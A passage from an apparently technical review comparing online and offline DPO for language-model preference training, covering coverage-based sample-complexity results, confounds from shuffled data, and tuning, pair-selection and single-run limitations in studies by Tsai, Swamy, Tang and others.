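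The formal result compares the total number of pairs needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With an initial distance of at most $R$ and bounded rewards, any method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs about

$$\max\!\big(R^2/\varepsilon^2,\;C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)\big).$$

Both methods need roughly $C(R)$ pairs to get started, so fresh sampling doesn't fix a policy that almost never produces good responses. Its advantage is that poor coverage increases the number of pairs it needs mainly at the beginning, whereas the offline method needs more pairs at every level of precision. If another model generated the offline data, the offline method depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting policy's, and the gap between the methods may shrink or grow.

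The theory assumes that a judge with the true preferences labels every fresh pair, so the online learner gets new information in each round. Tang et al. and Swamy et al. used reward models trained on the original pairs, so their online learners got no new information. The theory also assumes that DPO finds the exact optimum on each batch, in which case the order of examples within a dataset can't matter. It therefore can't explain why shuffling hurt IPO on three tasks. The shuffled datasets included many responses from the later, better policies, so improved coverage may be a large part of why fresh samples help, but it isn't the whole explanation, at least with IPO.

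Whether coverage counts as a confound depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to generate fresh samples needs to know their total effect, and holding coverage constant would leave out the benefit of better coverage. Testing whether samples must match the current policy does require holding coverage constant, as shuffling does. When the offline responses come from an unrelated model, their coverage differs from the start for reasons unrelated to refreshing, which is a confound for both questions.

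Kim, Yun and colleagues also prove that developers could obtain much of the coverage in advance. Their sampler draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to vary the features as informatively as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. The fixed distribution must be calculated for every prompt, which would be hard for a language model, and their reported experiments don't use it. But the result suggests that it would be useful to test how much of the online advantage remains when the offline learner has broad coverage from the start.

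"Coverage" also has more than one definition in this literature. Tajwar and colleagues measured how likely the preference data were under the starting policy, whereas Kim, Yun and colleagues measured how well the samples cover the optimal policy. The starting policy's own responses score well on the first measure however far that policy is from the optimum, but they may score very poorly on the second.

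### Tuning, selected pairs and single runs

Tsai and colleagues' study of Direct Nash Optimization shows how large the remaining sources of error can be. The method aims for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In the practical version, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, GPT-4o adds another and scores them all, and DPO trains the policy on pairs whose scores differ enough. The updated policy then generates new responses for the next round.

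Choosing between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, as much as most of the sampling effects in the table. Tsai and colleagues' online DPO run finished at 29.9%, below both the untrained Llama model at 31.7% and offline DPO at 37.0%. They do not conclude from this that fresh samples do harm, because they had tuned only the learning rate for online DPO.

They also warn that a sweep over one setting "does not isolate one factor". Raising the number of samples per prompt from one to seven increased the number of selected pairs from 6,733 to 68,819, which meant about ten times as many updates. Raising the minimum score difference from one to five cut the pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The win rate changed by little more than 2 points in either sweep, but better pairs could have offset the harm from having fewer of them.

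The way pairs are selected affects other comparisons too. Swamy and colleagues paired the best and worst of 25 responses. If rewards are normally distributed, the rewards of these two responses differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. Choosing the extremes also favors responses that the reward model misjudges, since a response can rank first because it is good or because the reward model's score is too high. A fair offline control would select its pairs by the same rule.

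One result from Tsai and colleagues seems to favour older data. Their full method mixes in pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of those from the round before. Leaving them out lowered the length-corrected win rate by 9.9 points compared with the most similar run, but the uncorrected rate by only 3.5. Old pairs may stop a policy from returning to mistakes it had already unlearned. But every result in the study comes from a single run, and Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the length correction works for answers as long as the ones their models wrote.

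Repeated runs are more common in the other studies, but there are still few of them. Swamy and colleagues used three seeds, and Kim, Yun and colleagues used five on summarisation. Most studies report standard errors that cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. The models are also small, and no policy in the table has more than 11 billion parameters. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on shuffled data came closer to matching online training as the policy grew, so the relative importance of order and coverage may be different in the much larger models that developers now train.

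Tsai and colleagues identified but did not run the control that would have been most informative about sampling. It would run offline DPO on the first round's pairs, with the same starting model, selection rule, prompts and number of updates as the full method.
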